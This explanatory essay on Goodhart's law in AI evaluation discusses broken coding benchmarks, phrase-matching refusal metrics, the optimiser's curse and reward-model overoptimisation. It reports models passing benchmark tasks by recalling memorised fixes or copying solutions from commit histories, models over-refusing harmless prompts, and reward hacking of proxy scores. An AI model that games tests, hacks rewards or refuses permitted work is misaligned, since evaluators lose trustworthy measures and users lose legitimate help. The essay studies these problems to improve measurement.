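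OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation and rejected other working fixes. In another 18.8%, they checked for features missing from the problem description. One problem was to show type hints in a diagram, but its tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the description. A correct fix that used any other name failed, much as text A scores zero because it lacks the word "bride".

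The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with, where faulty tests are bound to be over-represented. It comes to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the whole set. That is still a lot for a benchmark whose best score had risen only six percentage points in half a year, to 80.9%. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem statements, so the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. While working on one, it recalled a parameter that the tests required but the description didn't. The narrow tests had been a validity problem since the release, and they started to reward memory once models knew the answers.

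Public code can end up in training data without anyone aiming at the benchmark, so that later fault isn't necessarily a case of Goodhart's law. Bean and colleagues describe a process closer to the law, in which many developers try to improve on a popular benchmark and the methods that survive are those that suit that particular benchmark.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks to be broken (27.4% of all tasks), and engineers who reviewed the same flagged tasks judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of all tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others covered so little of the requested feature that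 an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

Excluding tasks that are too easy, the engineers' count leaves about 25% of the benchmark with tests or instructions that work against a correct answer. A model that failed all of those could score at most 75%, yet the best pass rate was 80.3%, so models must be passing some tasks where a correct fix isn't enough. They may infer the missing requirement from the surrounding code or already have the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The forum page *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* includes an individual's audit of the whole set, which found 15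 to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate, which also includes tasks that are too easy.

### Detecting refusals by fixed phrases

Safety researchers still use a metric much like the wedding count to measure over-refusal, which is when a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones. They send the model harmless prompts and often count a reply as a refusal if it contains a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

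Röttger and colleagues compared human labels with a script that searched for typical refusal phrases at the start of each model reply. They wrote 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and labelled the replies by hand as full refusals, partial refusals or compliance.

| Model | Full or partial refusals, by hand | Refusals by phrase matching |
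|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 48.4% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 18.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 1.6% |

(A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message.)

The script ranks the models correctly, which Röttger and colleagues count in its favour, but the gaps it measures between them are less reliable. GPT-4 does more than ten percentage points better than Mistral with the safety prompt when people label the replies, but only two points better when the script does. The script flagged 33 of GPT-4's replies as refusals and people found only 21, so at least 12 were false positives. One of these began, "I'm sorry to hear about your hamster", and went on to answer the question, which was about disposing of a dead hamster.

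Whether the script overcounts or undercounts Llama 2's refusals depends on the definition of refusal. With its original system prompt, the model fully refused 38% of the prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, for example by objecting to "killing time" at an airport and then suggesting ways to pass it. The script's 48.4% is too high for full refusals alone and too low for full and partial refusals combined. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) reports the same problem with replies that complain first and then comply. Its solution was to search each reply for an answer before looking for an apology. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) includes tasks on politeness and offensiveness, but its list of refusal phrases contains "no," at the start of a reply, so it would flag "No, this comment is polite" as a refusal.

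Missed refusals can be a bigger problem than false positives. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) tested a phrase list on 50 hand-labelled replies to harmful requests. The list produced no false positives but found only 36% of the refusals. Its accuracy of 68% implies that 25 of the replies were refusals and that the list found 9 of them. A safety classifier, a language model that sorts texts into safe and unsafe, found 84% of the refusals.

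Other studies give more support to phrase matching. In *SCANS* (2024), which steers models away from over-refusal, phrase matching came close to the judgements of three hired raters for two models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) cites a similar comparison to defend its own use of phrase matching, and adds that phrase matching is easier to reproduce than a commercial judge's verdicts. It also reports that a safety classifier usually found less over-refusal than phrase matching did, but it treats phrase matching as the baseline, so the comparison can't show which method was wrong. Using a model instead of phrases doesn't guarantee better results. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), keyword matching reached only 37.4% agreement with human annotators, and two general-purpose safety classifiers did about as badly, at 40.8% and 37.2%.

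The results probably differ so much because models differ in how they refuse. A list works well on a model that always apologises in the same words, but steering can change those words. *SCANS* notes that steered models may refuse in more fixed phrases, which a list catches more easily. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered models with eleven different refusal vectors. They found that the vectors had similar effects on how often a model refused but different effects on how it refused, which included citing policy, asking for missing details and deflecting the question.

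Recall may therefore differ between the two settings a steering study compares. If a model refuses 40% of harmless prompts both before and after steering, but the word list's recall rises from 60% to 90%, the measured refusal rate rises from 24% to 36%. A researcher can detect the change in recall by hand-labelling a sample of replies from each setting, but not by labelling replies from the unsteered model alone.

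## Regressional Goodhart: selecting on a noisy measure

Even with a flawless word list, a researcher who picks the steering vector with the highest average count should expect it to score lower on a new batch of completions, because its first batch was probably lucky. This is regressional Goodhart, the simplest of the four variants that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish, and a short formula gives its size.

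### A score with an error in it

Let G be the target property, M the score and ξ (the Greek letter xi) the error, so that

M = G + ξ.

Suppose that G and the error both follow normal distributions (bell curves) among the candidates, with means μ and zero. Suppose also that they are independent, so a candidate's luck is unrelated to its quality. If a candidate scored m, what value of G should the researcher expect?

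Let r be the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between candidates:

r = var(G) / (var(G) + var(ξ)).

Now predict that a candidate's G differs from the mean by r(M − μ), and call the part that this prediction misses D:

D = (G − μ) − r(M − μ).

Because G and ξ are independent, the covariance of G with M is just var(G). The covariance of D with M is therefore var(G) − r·(var(G) + var(ξ)), which is zero by the definition of r. When quantities are jointly normal, zero covariance implies independence, so D averages zero whatever the score. This leaves

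E[G | M = m] = μ + r(m − μ),

where the left-hand side is the average of G among candidates that scored m. If r is 1, the score is exact. If r is 0, the score is pure noise and the best guess for every candidate is the mean. In between, the researcher should move each score part of the way back towards the mean.

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. It works in both directions, so the vector in last place is probably better than its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the same formula and shows that it also holds approximately if the error isn't normal but stays within narrow limits.

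### Twenty steering vectors

Here is an invented example. A researcher has twenty steering vectors. Their true average counts, which she would get from an endless supply of completions, have a mean of 0.80 words and a standard deviation of 0.10. She measures each vector on 100 completions. If the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of each average is √(0.80/100), or about 0.09. Taking G to be the true average count for now,

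r = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.09²) = 0.0100 / 0.0181 ≈ 0.55.

The measured averages have a standard deviation of √0.0181, or about 0.135. The highest of twenty draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so she should expect the winner to score about 0.25 above the mean. Its true advantage will average 0.55 × 0.25, or about 0.14, and the other 0.11 is luck.

Choosing by the count was still worthwhile. A vector picked at random would have had no advantage on average, and the truly best of the twenty would have had an advantage of about 0.19. She got roughly three quarters of that improvement, but she would be wrong to report her vector's advantage as 0.25.

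Trying more vectors increases both the real gain and the overstatement:

| Vectors tried | Winner's measured advantage | True advantage | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.15 |

If all twenty vectors were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still score about 0.17 above the mean. The placement test on GPT-2 compared only three positions, and the best scored 0.077 words above their average, close to the 0.075 expected from luck alone.

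So far the error has been sampling error in the count, which the researcher can reduce by generating more completions. With 400 per vector, the standard error halves and r rises to 0.83. But she wants texts about weddings, and the count is an imperfect measure of topic, which adds a second error. Generating more completions doesn't remove this error, because completions from the same vector tend to use the same vocabulary.

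Suppose half the variance in the true average counts comes from how much the vectors make the model write about weddings, and half from such habits. Then only about 0.07 of the winner's measured lead of 0.25 reflects the topic. With unlimited completions, the winner would lead by about 0.19, of which 0.09 would reflect the topic. To remove the rest of the error, she needs a different measure, such as having people read the texts.

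### The optimiser's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same problem in business decisions. When analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate, that option turns out, on average, to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

"Unbiased" means only that the errors average out among options with the same true value. They needn't average out among options with the same estimate, and an executive reading the report knows only the estimate. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) uses the effect to explain why the supermarket checkout lane you choose tends to be slower than you expected.

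If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, all of it error. With thirty options, it averages about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

The disappointment shrinks when the options' true values differ, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It shrinks more slowly than the original paper reported, an error that Smith and Winkler (2007) attributed in a correction to a fault in their simulation. If the true values of three options are one standard deviation of the error apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and should expect a disappointment of 0.54, not 0.22. At two standard deviations apart, she picks the best option 92% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.21, about four times the published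 figure.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the curse is a problem with the estimate and doesn't mean the decision was bad. He notes that the winner's curse in bidding has a similar mathematical structure. A firm that wins a contract with the lowest bid has probably underestimated its costs.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* suggests that regressional Goodhart is merely the error that any imperfect proxy leaves, which is "beside the point of the Law". In the normal model, this objection is largely right. The formula for E[G | M = m] is the same before and after selection, and the candidate with the highest score still has the highest expected G. But the correlation between score and target falls among the selected candidates, because their scores are close together.

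### When selection does harm

With independent normal errors, a higher score always means a higher expected target value. Gao and colleagues trained small reward models, which are language models that score answers in place of human raters, to imitate a larger reward model whose scores they treated as the truth. As they selected harder on a small model's score, the true score first rose and then fell, which they used to show that independent normal errors alone couldn't explain their results.

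One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of ten answers, a small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of a hundred, it scored an answer about a tornado highest. The tornado answer got a much higher score from the small model than the sponge answer (0.90 against 0.23), but its true score was lower (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000, about a pothole, scored well on both. This is only one question, but it shows how a large error can put a bad answer first.

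El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that the outcome depends on the tails of the distributions of the target and the error, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. They kept the equation M = G + ξ and mostly assumed that target and error were independent. A normal distribution has thin tails, so an error of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. In a power-law tail, doubling the size of an error only divides its probability by a fixed factor, about six in one of their examples, so huge errors are uncommon but never negligible.

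Suppose the target can't exceed 1 and the researcher accepts only scores above 50. Every candidate she accepts has an error of at least 49. With power-law errors, the larger the error a candidate needs to pass the threshold, the further its actual error tends to exceed that minimum. A poor candidate needs a slightly larger error than a good one, so its score is slightly higher on average. Score and target are therefore negatively correlated among the accepted candidates.

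Exponential errors are a borderline case, because the expected overshoot is the same for good and poor candidates. Once the threshold exceeds the highest possible target, the scores of accepted candidates contain no information about the target. If the target is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the errors average 0.1, the average target among accepted candidates levels off at about 0.90.

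Majka and El-Mhamdi later classified the outcomes differently, so the same case can have two labels:

| Target and error | Average target as the threshold rises | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both normal | Keeps rising | Very weak | Benign |
| Bounded target, exponential error | Levels off below the maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Bounded target, power-law error | Rises, then falls back to the average without selection | Strong | Weak |
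| Exponential target, with heavy-tailed errors that are larger when the target is low | Falls to the minimum | Not studied | Strong |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect strong when score and target become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi call it strong only when the target falls to its minimum. By their definition, the third case is weak, because selection eventually leaves the researcher no better or worse off than choosing at random.

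In the last case, the error depends on the target. A very high score is almost certainly due to a very large error, and the largest errors belong to the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi found that the target falls faster when the error has a thinner tail, so a thin tail isn't always safer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed a worse case, in which the target has no lower limit and its average keeps falling as selection gets stronger. The error there averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the target, so checking its mean and variance wouldn't reveal the problem.

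A high correlation between score and target doesn't guarantee that selection is safe either. For power-law errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest selecting no more narrowly than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, and that selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the example with twenty vectors, the correlation between measured and true averages was only about 0.74, but choosing the top one in twenty still helped because both distributions were normal. Harm can also begin only when selection is very narrow. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave both target and error power-law tails, one of their plots showed no harm until they selected roughly the top one in four million.

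El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommendation algorithm with 100,000 different settings. The score differed from the target only in underestimating how far past content would shape users' stated preferences, and their correlation was 0.8. The setting with the highest score, 61,099, achieved only 986 on the target, although another setting achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this toy simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows how badly the top choice can fail even when the overall correlation is high.

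### Does the word count fit the model?

A completion of 40 tokens, the length used in the layer sweep on GPT-2, can contain at most 40 listed words. The errors in the word count are therefore bounded, and theorems about selection thresholds that rise without limit don't strictly apply. The average count over 100 independent completions is also likely to be close to normally distributed, so a normal model reasonably describes the sampling error when choosing among twenty vectors. This error should make the chosen vector's measured score too high on average, but it shouldn't make the selection harmful.

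The limit protects a researcher much less when they select single completions. If a typical completion contains one listed word, a score of 40 is still forty times the typical score. Gao and colleagues' result for bounded errors applies only when the errors are small. A completion with the maximum score can only be a string of listed words, however the errors are distributed at lower scores.

Independence is doubtful too, at least for the gap between count and topic, because the list catches less of the more varied wedding writing. If a and b are the variances of target and error and c is their covariance, the normal model gives a slope of

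(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

in place of r. Majka and El-Mhamdi derive this slope for high thresholds and assume that the target varies more than the error. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. For example, a = 0.01, b = 0.04 and c = −0.015 give −0.25. Selecting vectors with higher counts would then select vectors that make the model write less about weddings, even though both distributions have thin tails.

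The formula also assumes that the error is the same size for every vector. If two vectors behaved like the invented settings A (one listed word in nine texts out of ten) and B (six listed words in three texts out of ten), their standard errors over 100 completions would be 0.03 and 0.27. A researcher who compares raw averages will tend to favour erratic vectors like the second, because they are more likely to get a very lucky batch.

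### Retesting, shrinking and reporting

The simplest guard is to generate fresh completions from the winner and report only their average. Since the researcher didn't use them to choose the vector, their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. In the example, she should expect the winner's lead to drop from 0.25 to about 0.14. The average of another 100 completions would have a standard error of about 0.10, too large to distinguish a lead of 0.14 from zero. With 1,000, it would be about 0.03.

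Retesting the chosen vector corrects the estimate of its score but doesn't find a better vector. If she retests the top five and reports the best of the five new averages, she is again selecting partly on luck, though less than before. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* recommends putting most of the extra measurement into the options that look best, which would improve the choice. She would then need a final batch of completions, not used in choosing, to estimate the chosen vector's score.

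She can also shrink the estimates by replacing each vector's measured average m with μ + r(m − μ). Smith and Winkler recommend a Bayesian version, which they call "disciplined skepticism". It combines each estimate with a prior distribution, which describes which true values were plausible before the measurement.

If all the errors are equally large, shrinking leaves the ranking unchanged. It can change the ranking when some vectors have been tested more than others. Suppose one vector averages 1.05 words over 50 completions and another averages 1.00 over 1,000. With the mean and spread from the example, the shrunken estimates are 0.90 and 0.99, so the second vector is the better choice. Another commenter illustrated this with ten boxes of gold coins. Nine held 45 coins each but had unreliable labels, one of which read 60. The tenth held 50 and was labelled accurately, but anyone choosing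 by the labels alone would have taken a box with 45.

To shrink correctly, the researcher has to estimate r from the same noisy data. She can subtract the error variance, 0.0081, from the variance of the twenty measured averages. But a variance estimated from twenty values is typically off by about a third, so her estimate of r could easily be from 0.34 to 0.66. The winner's estimated advantage would then be from about 0.08 to 0.17.

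The prior may also have the wrong shape. If nineteen vectors are mediocre and one is a breakthrough, a normal prior will pull the estimate for the breakthrough too far towards the others. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) addresses this by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor alongside a common one, so that the model can shrink some results less than others. More broadly, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that Bayesian corrections are often too hard to compute and can be trusted only if the prior reflects the world well enough.

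In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues examined an alternative, the parametric bootstrap. To apply it to the vectors, a researcher would fit a model to the results, use it to simulate the whole contest many times, and measure how far the simulated winners' scores exceed their true values. The researcher would then subtract that amount from the real winner's score. This avoids an explicit prior, but the correction is only as good as the fitted model.

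Finally, she can report how many vectors she tried, as well as the standard error. The usual 95% interval around the winner's original average will miss the true average about one time in five instead of one in twenty, nearly always because the true average is lower. A reader who knows that she chose the winner from twenty vectors can allow for this.

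## Extremal Goodhart: pushing a measure past its usual range

Retesting a steering vector on fresh completions exposes a lucky score, but some high scores hold up on every retest and are still misleading. Suppose a researcher has read several hundred ordinary texts and found that those with two or three wedding words are nearly always about weddings. She knows how count and topic are related for counts from zero to about three, but not what a text with fifteen wedding words in forty tokens is about, because hardly anyone writes such texts. Strong optimisation can produce them. If she treats fifteen wedding words as even better evidence than three, she is extrapolating, and extremal Goodhart occurs when that extrapolation fails.

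The relation between the word count and how much the model writes about weddings is likely to change at high counts. While the model still writes mostly about other things, it can easily raise the count by writing more about weddings. Once every sentence is about a wedding, the count can rise much further only if the model repeats listed words or leaves out the words between them. The high count is not due to chance, so ten thousand more completions would only confirm it.

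Gao and colleagues give answer length as another example. A reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better may keep scoring longer answers higher even after the extra text stops helping. They had seen trained models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### Steering summaries at strengths from −5 to 5

The best evidence on topic scores at extreme settings comes from summarisation. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered thirteen Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. The models summarised chat dialogues, news articles and scientific papers, usually 250 texts per setting. They were steered for topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability at eleven strengths: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2 and ±5. A negative strength subtracts the steering vector, which pushes the model away from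 the property.

Braun and colleagues built each vector from many pairs of texts, whereas the GPT-2 team had used a single pair of phrases. The news dataset, NEWTS, comes with descriptions of 50 topics. For each topic, they subtracted the activations for each of the other 49 descriptions from those for the target description, and averaged the differences. Their vectors differ in size from the GPT-2 ones, so a strength of 5 isn't comparable between the two studies.

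These experiments show which texts a researcher would get if she chose the steering strength with the highest score. They don't demonstrate Goodhart's law by themselves, because raising the strength step by step doesn't select for a high score.

### Three ways to score a topic

All the topic scores rely on a topic model, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same documents. Each group has a list of top words with weights. One list begins with "children", "child", "parents" and "birth". Braun and colleagues describe three scores:

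- For the *lemmatised* score, a program reduces every word to its dictionary form, so that "parents" matches "parent". It then adds up the weights of the top words present in the summary and divides by the total weight of all the top words.
- The *tokenised* score is the share of the summary's tokens that match tokens from the top words.
- For the *dictionary* score, the topic model estimates from the summary's word counts how much of it belongs to each topic, and the score is the target topic's share.

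The tokenised score is the one most like the wedding count, except that it adjusts for length. None of the three scores depends on word order, so shuffling a summary's words into nonsense would not change them.

For the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the scores on news articles were as follows:

| Score | No steering | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
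| Lemmatised | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Tokenised | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Stemmed | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Average | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The average includes a fourth score, based on word stems, which Braun and colleagues list in their results but don't describe with the others. They round the spread of the topic scores to 0.0, so a reader can't tell whether the rise from 0.14 to 0.16 is more than noise. Asking for the topic in the prompt also gave a score of 0.16, with hardly any effect on the quality of the text.

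At strength 2, the dictionary score more than doubled and the tokenised score doubled, but the lemmatised score rose by less than 40%. Repetition could explain the difference. Every repeat of "children" raises the share of matching tokens, but it adds nothing to the lemmatised score if the program counts each top word only once. The description suggests that it does, but isn't explicit.

All three scores rose with every step up to strength 2. At strength 5 the text broke down and the topic scores fell too, so the score can fall along with the quality of the text. A researcher who chose among these strengths by topic score alone would have picked 2 and avoided the worst texts. The scores may have fallen because the broken text contained fewer topic words. For instance, when Braun and colleagues steered Llama 1B strongly away from toxicity, it wrote long strings of "and" and "the". They tested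 no strengths between 2 and 5, so the scores may have peaked well above 2.

Sentiment is a clearer case of a misleading score. In Llama 8B, sentiment scores rose with steering strength across the range, but above a strength of 1.5 the summaries became steadily less like the ones people had written for the same articles. Someone choosing the strength by sentiment score would have picked 5.

### Invented facts, then repeated words

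Braun and colleagues describe two stages of damage. In the first, the models invented facts that suited the steering. For a news article about Finnair's flights over Ukraine, Llama 1B without steering wrote that people had criticised the airline on social media. With steering towards positive sentiment at strength 1.5, it wrote that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

To measure this, the team had people check 25 summaries per setting for contradictions of the source. For Llama 1B, they found 4 without steering, 10 at a sentiment strength of −1.5 and 9 at 1.5. For Llama 8B, they found 1, 3 and 4 at the same settings. These counts are small enough that a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would turn up in about 18% of comparisons even if steering had no effect. However, the steered summaries had more contradictions than the unsteered ones in all four comparisons.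 Steering Llama 1B for readability produced 7 and 5 contradictions, which fits the team's view that changing a summary's content is riskier than changing its style.

Nobody counted contradictions under topic steering, where the first stage of damage would be harder to classify. If a wedding vector makes a model add a wedding to the summary of an article that has none, the text is about a wedding and the word count should rise. Adding the wedding is a failure only if the target property is an accurate summary that concentrates on weddings. The GPT-2 completions had no source to contradict, so they couldn't have this problem.

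In the second stage, at higher strengths, the models repeated words associated with the steering direction. The collapse was worst for toxicity, which the models' safety training works against. Llama 1B eventually repeated a single swear word. Its average score on one toxicity classifier rose from 0.00 to 0.27 at strength 2, where the text was already becoming incoherent, so a researcher could have mistaken the collapse for successful steering. Larger models stayed coherent at higher strengths than the small ones did.

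### Checking the quality metrics against a judge

Because the quality metrics are also proxies, Braun and colleagues compared them with the ratings of a language-model judge, GPT-5 mini, on 250 summaries. The judge rated fluency, simplicity and faithfulness to the source from 0 to 1. BERTScore measures how close a summary is in meaning to a reference summary. Distinct-2 measures variety by dividing the number of different pairs of neighbouring words by the total number of pairs.

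| Strength | Faithfulness (judge) | BERTScore | Fluency (judge) | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.44 |

Across all eleven strengths, BERTScore correlates with the judge's faithfulness ratings, and Distinct-2 with its fluency ratings, at 0.98 or higher. Because these correlations are between averages, they support using the metrics to compare strengths, but the metrics could still be poor at telling a good summary from a bad one at the same strength.

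Braun and colleagues say the substantial damage occurs at strengths above 2, but the judge's fluency ratings had already fallen by almost a third at 1.5 and by more than half at 2.

The judge did not rate topic, so this comparison doesn't validate the topic scores. The summaries also seem to have been steered for readability, because the judge's simplicity rating rises from 0.02 at strength −5 to 0.94 at strength 0.5, so the damage from topic steering may begin at a different strength. People or a judge would have to rate how well topic-steered summaries stay on topic to find out whether the fall at strength 5 was a real loss of topic.

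### The overoptimisation curves of 2022

Gao and colleagues had fitted formulas to a rise and fall of this kind in 2022. They treated the "gold" scores from their large reward model as the truth and optimised against the small proxy models in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model to produce answers that the proxy scores highly.

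They measured optimisation by the KL divergence between the optimised model's outputs and the original model's. For best-of-n,

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

so it grows only with the logarithm of n. With d = √KL, the average gold score R, counted from zero for the original model, followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and on the method. For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gold score peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or the best of about 148 answers. The gain would disappear at a KL divergence of 16, or the best of about 24 million. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1).

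Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They admit that the reinforcement-learning formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxy models had smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes most of the β term to extremal Goodhart, arguing that optimisation pushes answers away from those the proxy was trained on. This is an interpretation, since the paper does not separately test how far the answers had moved from the training data. The interpretation fits the finding that independent normal errors alone can't make the gold score fall.

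### What newer studies confirm and revise

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If a proxy learns from M comparisons between answers and the optimised model may move a KL divergence of K from the original, the achievable gain grows roughly as

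√(min{log M, K}).

The logic is that of picking the best of many random draws. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers, and in this model they contain no information about any others, so nobody can expect to do better than the best of 2M. The KL budget sets a similar limit, because a divergence of K is roughly the cost of picking the best of e^K answers. More exactly, if each prompt makes a share p of all answers relevant, the gain is at most

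σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, three proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, whether they used best-of-n or adjusted the output probabilities directly.

The square-root rise with K agrees with the first part of the older curves. The new result is that the safe amount of optimisation depends weakly on the amount of data. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by about 25%, and the useful KL budget by log 100, or about 4.6. Beyond that budget the rule predicts a plateau. It doesn't explain the later fall in the older curves, because it describes the best gain possible from the data, and a badly optimised model can do worse. Like Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so neither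 study includes the errors that human raters make.

Theory also supports the fall at large n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-n overoptimises when n is large and the reward model has a fixed amount of error.

### Proxies that nobody can push too far

Could a researcher avoid the problem by finding a proxy that never turns against her? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made the question precise. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it consists of the probabilities of the next token after every possible text. Write J(π) for the average true score of a policy π and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy score. The proxy is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

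Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π) and J(π′) < J(π).

It is unhackable if no such pair exists, so that an increase in the average proxy score can never lower the average true score.

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, two unhackable scores must rank all policies identically unless one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem requires the set of policies to contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all policies sufficiently similar to it.

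This happens because both averages are linear in how often the policy does each thing. Suppose 50% of a model's texts are wedding stories with two listed words each, 10% are spam with five, and 40% are other texts with none. The average count is 1.5. If wedding stories fall to 40% and spam rises to 20%, the average count rises to 1.8. The change is small, and neither mixture is extreme. Unless two linear scores rank every mixture identically, some change in the shares will raise one score and lower the other.

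Because of the open-set condition, the theorem doesn't apply to a researcher choosing among eleven steering strengths, who has a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a corrected version of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which covers finite sets. As long as the policies don't all lie on one line in terms of how often they do each thing, every true score has at least one unhackable proxy that isn't constant and doesn't rank the policies exactly as the true score does. The word count need not be such a proxy. The first theorem is more relevant to training, where the parameters can change in arbitrarily small steps.

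*Correlated Proxies* (2024) objects that the definition is far too strict, since hardly any useful proxy meets it. A definition should separate reasonable proxies from scores that were never related to the goal, but hackability puts both in the same class. Hackability also establishes only that a bad step exists, but an evaluator wants to know how likely optimisation is to take it.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, used small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross, to measure how often optimising a proxy first raises the true score and then lowers it. They generated random pairs of true and proxy scores of varying similarity and optimised the proxy more and more strongly. This happened in 19.3% of the experiments. The frequency depends on how they drew the scores and isn't an estimate for language models, but it shows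 that a hackable proxy can often be fully optimised without the true score falling.

Their explanation is geometric. The possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the true score each point in a direction through it. If the angle between them is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction at first improves both. Eventually the optimiser reaches a face and can only move along it in a direction that still raises the proxy, which may lower the true score. The wedding count reaches a similar limit when every sentence is already about a wedding and only repetition can raise the count.

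### Adding a measure of fluency or repetition

The easiest safeguard is to track a measure that falls when the text degrades, and to reject any setting where it falls too far. In the judge comparison, a minimum Distinct-2 score of 0.80 would have allowed strength 1 and ruled out 1.5. Braun and colleagues found Distinct-2 the most sensitive of their fluency measures at moderate strengths.

Distinct-2 misses some obvious nonsense, though. The invented text "Wedding wedding the wedding is wedding and wedding" has seven pairs of neighbouring words, all different, so it gets a perfect 1.0. The single word "wedding" written eight times scores 1/7. Distinct-2 can also wrongly flag simple language, which uses a smaller vocabulary and repeats itself more. Perplexity can miss the repetition that Distinct-2 catches, because a loop of one phrase can look very predictable.

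A fluent but false summary passes both checks. Even comparison with reference summaries can miss early damage. For Llama 8B, similarity to the references stayed level at sentiment-steering strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, although people found more contradictions at both ends of that range than without steering. An evaluator who cares about accuracy therefore also needs to check facts against the source. Once she selects on the second measure, it comes under optimisation pressure too, which matters most when she combines it with the first in a single score.

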